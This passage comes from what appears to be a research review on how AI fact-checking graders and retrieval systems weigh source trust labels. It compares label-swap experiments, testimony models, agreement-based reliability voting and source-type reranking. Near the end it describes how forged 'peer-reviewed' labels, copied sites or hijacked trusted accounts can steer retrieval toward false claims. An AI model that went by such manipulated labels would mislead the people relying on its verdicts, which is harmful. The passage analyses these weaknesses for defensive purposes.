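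These are small improvements, and the copies did not reduce reversals. Of 29 claims whose verdicts changed in at least four of the five ordinary training runs, 23 still changed in all three runs with copies. With the 8B model, the copies had no detectable effect on the flip rate. The researchers used a smaller learning rate for that model, and each run lasted only 25 steps, so longer training might do more.

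### When a label should change the verdict

The two studies disagree about cases where a high-trust page supports a claim, a low-trust page contradicts it, and neither text shows which is right. If someone swaps the trust labels, an answer has to change sides to pass CSEG's sixth layer, but Su and colleagues would count that change as an error.

Under the norms for source labels, the right response depends on whether the text can settle the claim. The table uses the model of testimony with even prior odds, $a = 0.5$, and $r$ values of 0.8 for high-trust sources, 0.5 for medium and 0.2 for low. It treats the pages as independent.

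| Evidence under the original labels | Belief in the claim | After swapping high and low |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains a calculation that proves the claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A high-trust page supports the claim | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| High-trust supports, low-trust contradicts | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| High-trust supports, medium-trust contradicts | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Su and colleagues' rule is right for the calculation, and a changed verdict is a mistake. When there is only one page and no way to check it, a fall to 0.60 justifies lower confidence and perhaps "not enough information", but not "refutes". When pages conflict, CSEG's approach is right and the verdict should follow the more reliable source.

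Su and colleagues argue that a fixed verdict loses no information, because the model can lower its confidence instead. That works for a single page, but in the third row the model would have to keep the verdict "supports" while rating the claim as probably false.

Most of the trained 4B model's reversals occurred in the high-trust sets. The researchers also argue that weighing sources by reliability can't explain these reversals, because the swap lowers every high-trust source together. But these sets can also contain medium-trust and unrated sources, whose labels stay the same. Lowering the high-trust source can then justify a reversal, as the last row shows. The researchers don't report how many of the reversals fit this pattern.

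The label-swapped copies therefore seem to have corrected the less serious errors. They mainly reduced switches involving "not enough information" in the high-trust sets, and some of those switches were reasonable. They had almost no effect in sets that mixed high-trust and low-trust sources, where changing the verdict can also be justified.

The disagreement comes partly from differences in the question the model has to answer. Su and colleagues ask the model whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. If the model only has to judge what the pages state, labels are irrelevant, as they are when judging whether a citation supports a claim. CSEG's sixth layer concerns which source to believe, which requires some estimate of reliability.

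The studies also make different assumptions about who controls the labels. Su and colleagues assume that an attacker can change them. If so, a label is weak evidence and a fixed verdict is safer. Zhao and colleagues take the search service's authority levels as given.

A developer could train a grader on both kinds of case. When the text settles a claim, the correct verdict would be the same for both label versions. When sources conflict and the grader can't check them, the correct verdict would follow the sources' stated track records. Neither study included examples with known track records, so a grader couldn't learn from their data how much to discount an unreliable source.

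### Where reliability labels come from

Su and colleagues took their labels from a manual list of about 150 websites, then from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of about 6,100 sites, then from general rules for government and university web addresses. Lists like these are easy to inspect, but they reflect the judgment of whoever compiled them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images and text treat news brands, calls the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings contested and centered on English-language media, and treats them as one professional standard rather than the truth about any outlet.

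One rating per website also doesn't account for what the website is discussing. The ICE pages had a high label even though they were an agency's account of its own success. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) says a central weakness of general source ratings is that a source's credibility depends on the claim. It also notes that Ashkinaze and colleagues distinguish misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgment. Better labels can correct only the first error.

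A model could rate the sources itself, but the benefit may be small. *ConflictScore* (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers to questions about common misconceptions. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

An older approach estimates reliability from agreement between sources. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, had a language model answer the same set of questions from each source separately. All sources begin with equal votes, and the most popular answer to each question counts as correct. A source's estimated reliability $\hat{w}_i$ is the share of its answers that match, leaving out questions it can't answer. With $N$ sources, its new voting weight is

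$$v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$$

The procedure repeats until the weights settle. In a test on real claims, it estimated that one politician was right 17.5% of the time (16.5% according to fact-checkers) and another 53.9% (60.6% according to fact-checkers). For a social media account that shared breaking news, the estimate was 66.0% and the true figure was 73.8%. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to work less well on specialized topics, where there are fewer sources to compare.

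Agreement is a poor measure of reliability when sources copy one another. Suppose three sites repeat a supplement seller's claims and a trial registry disagrees with them on every question. The three sites win each vote and get a weight of 3, while the registry gets a weight of −1. The method would then treat the registry's support for a claim as a reason to reject it. Grouping pages by evidence root before the vote, as in CSEG's third layer, would give the seller one vote instead of three. That would leave a tie, so the system would still need other evidence about which source is reliable.

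Another option is to assign each type of source a reliability in advance. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied a document's similarity to the question by a fixed value for its type:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ by hand for each type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a collection of 120 health documents, the share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. The share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. The researchers describe the results as exploratory because they tested so few questions.

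The misleading documents in that test had honest labels, which made them easier to demote. An AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.24, while a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.57. If the page's author labels it "peer-reviewed", its score rises to 0.76 and it outranks the article. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tested documents with forged labels and found them harder to suppress.

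A grader trained to rely on source labels has the same weakness unless the evaluator assigns those labels, for example by looking up the page's web address in a separate list. Even this safeguard fails if someone takes over a trusted site or account. Hwang and colleagues warn that a hacked account could suddenly spread false information, and the source would keep its high rating until the next update.
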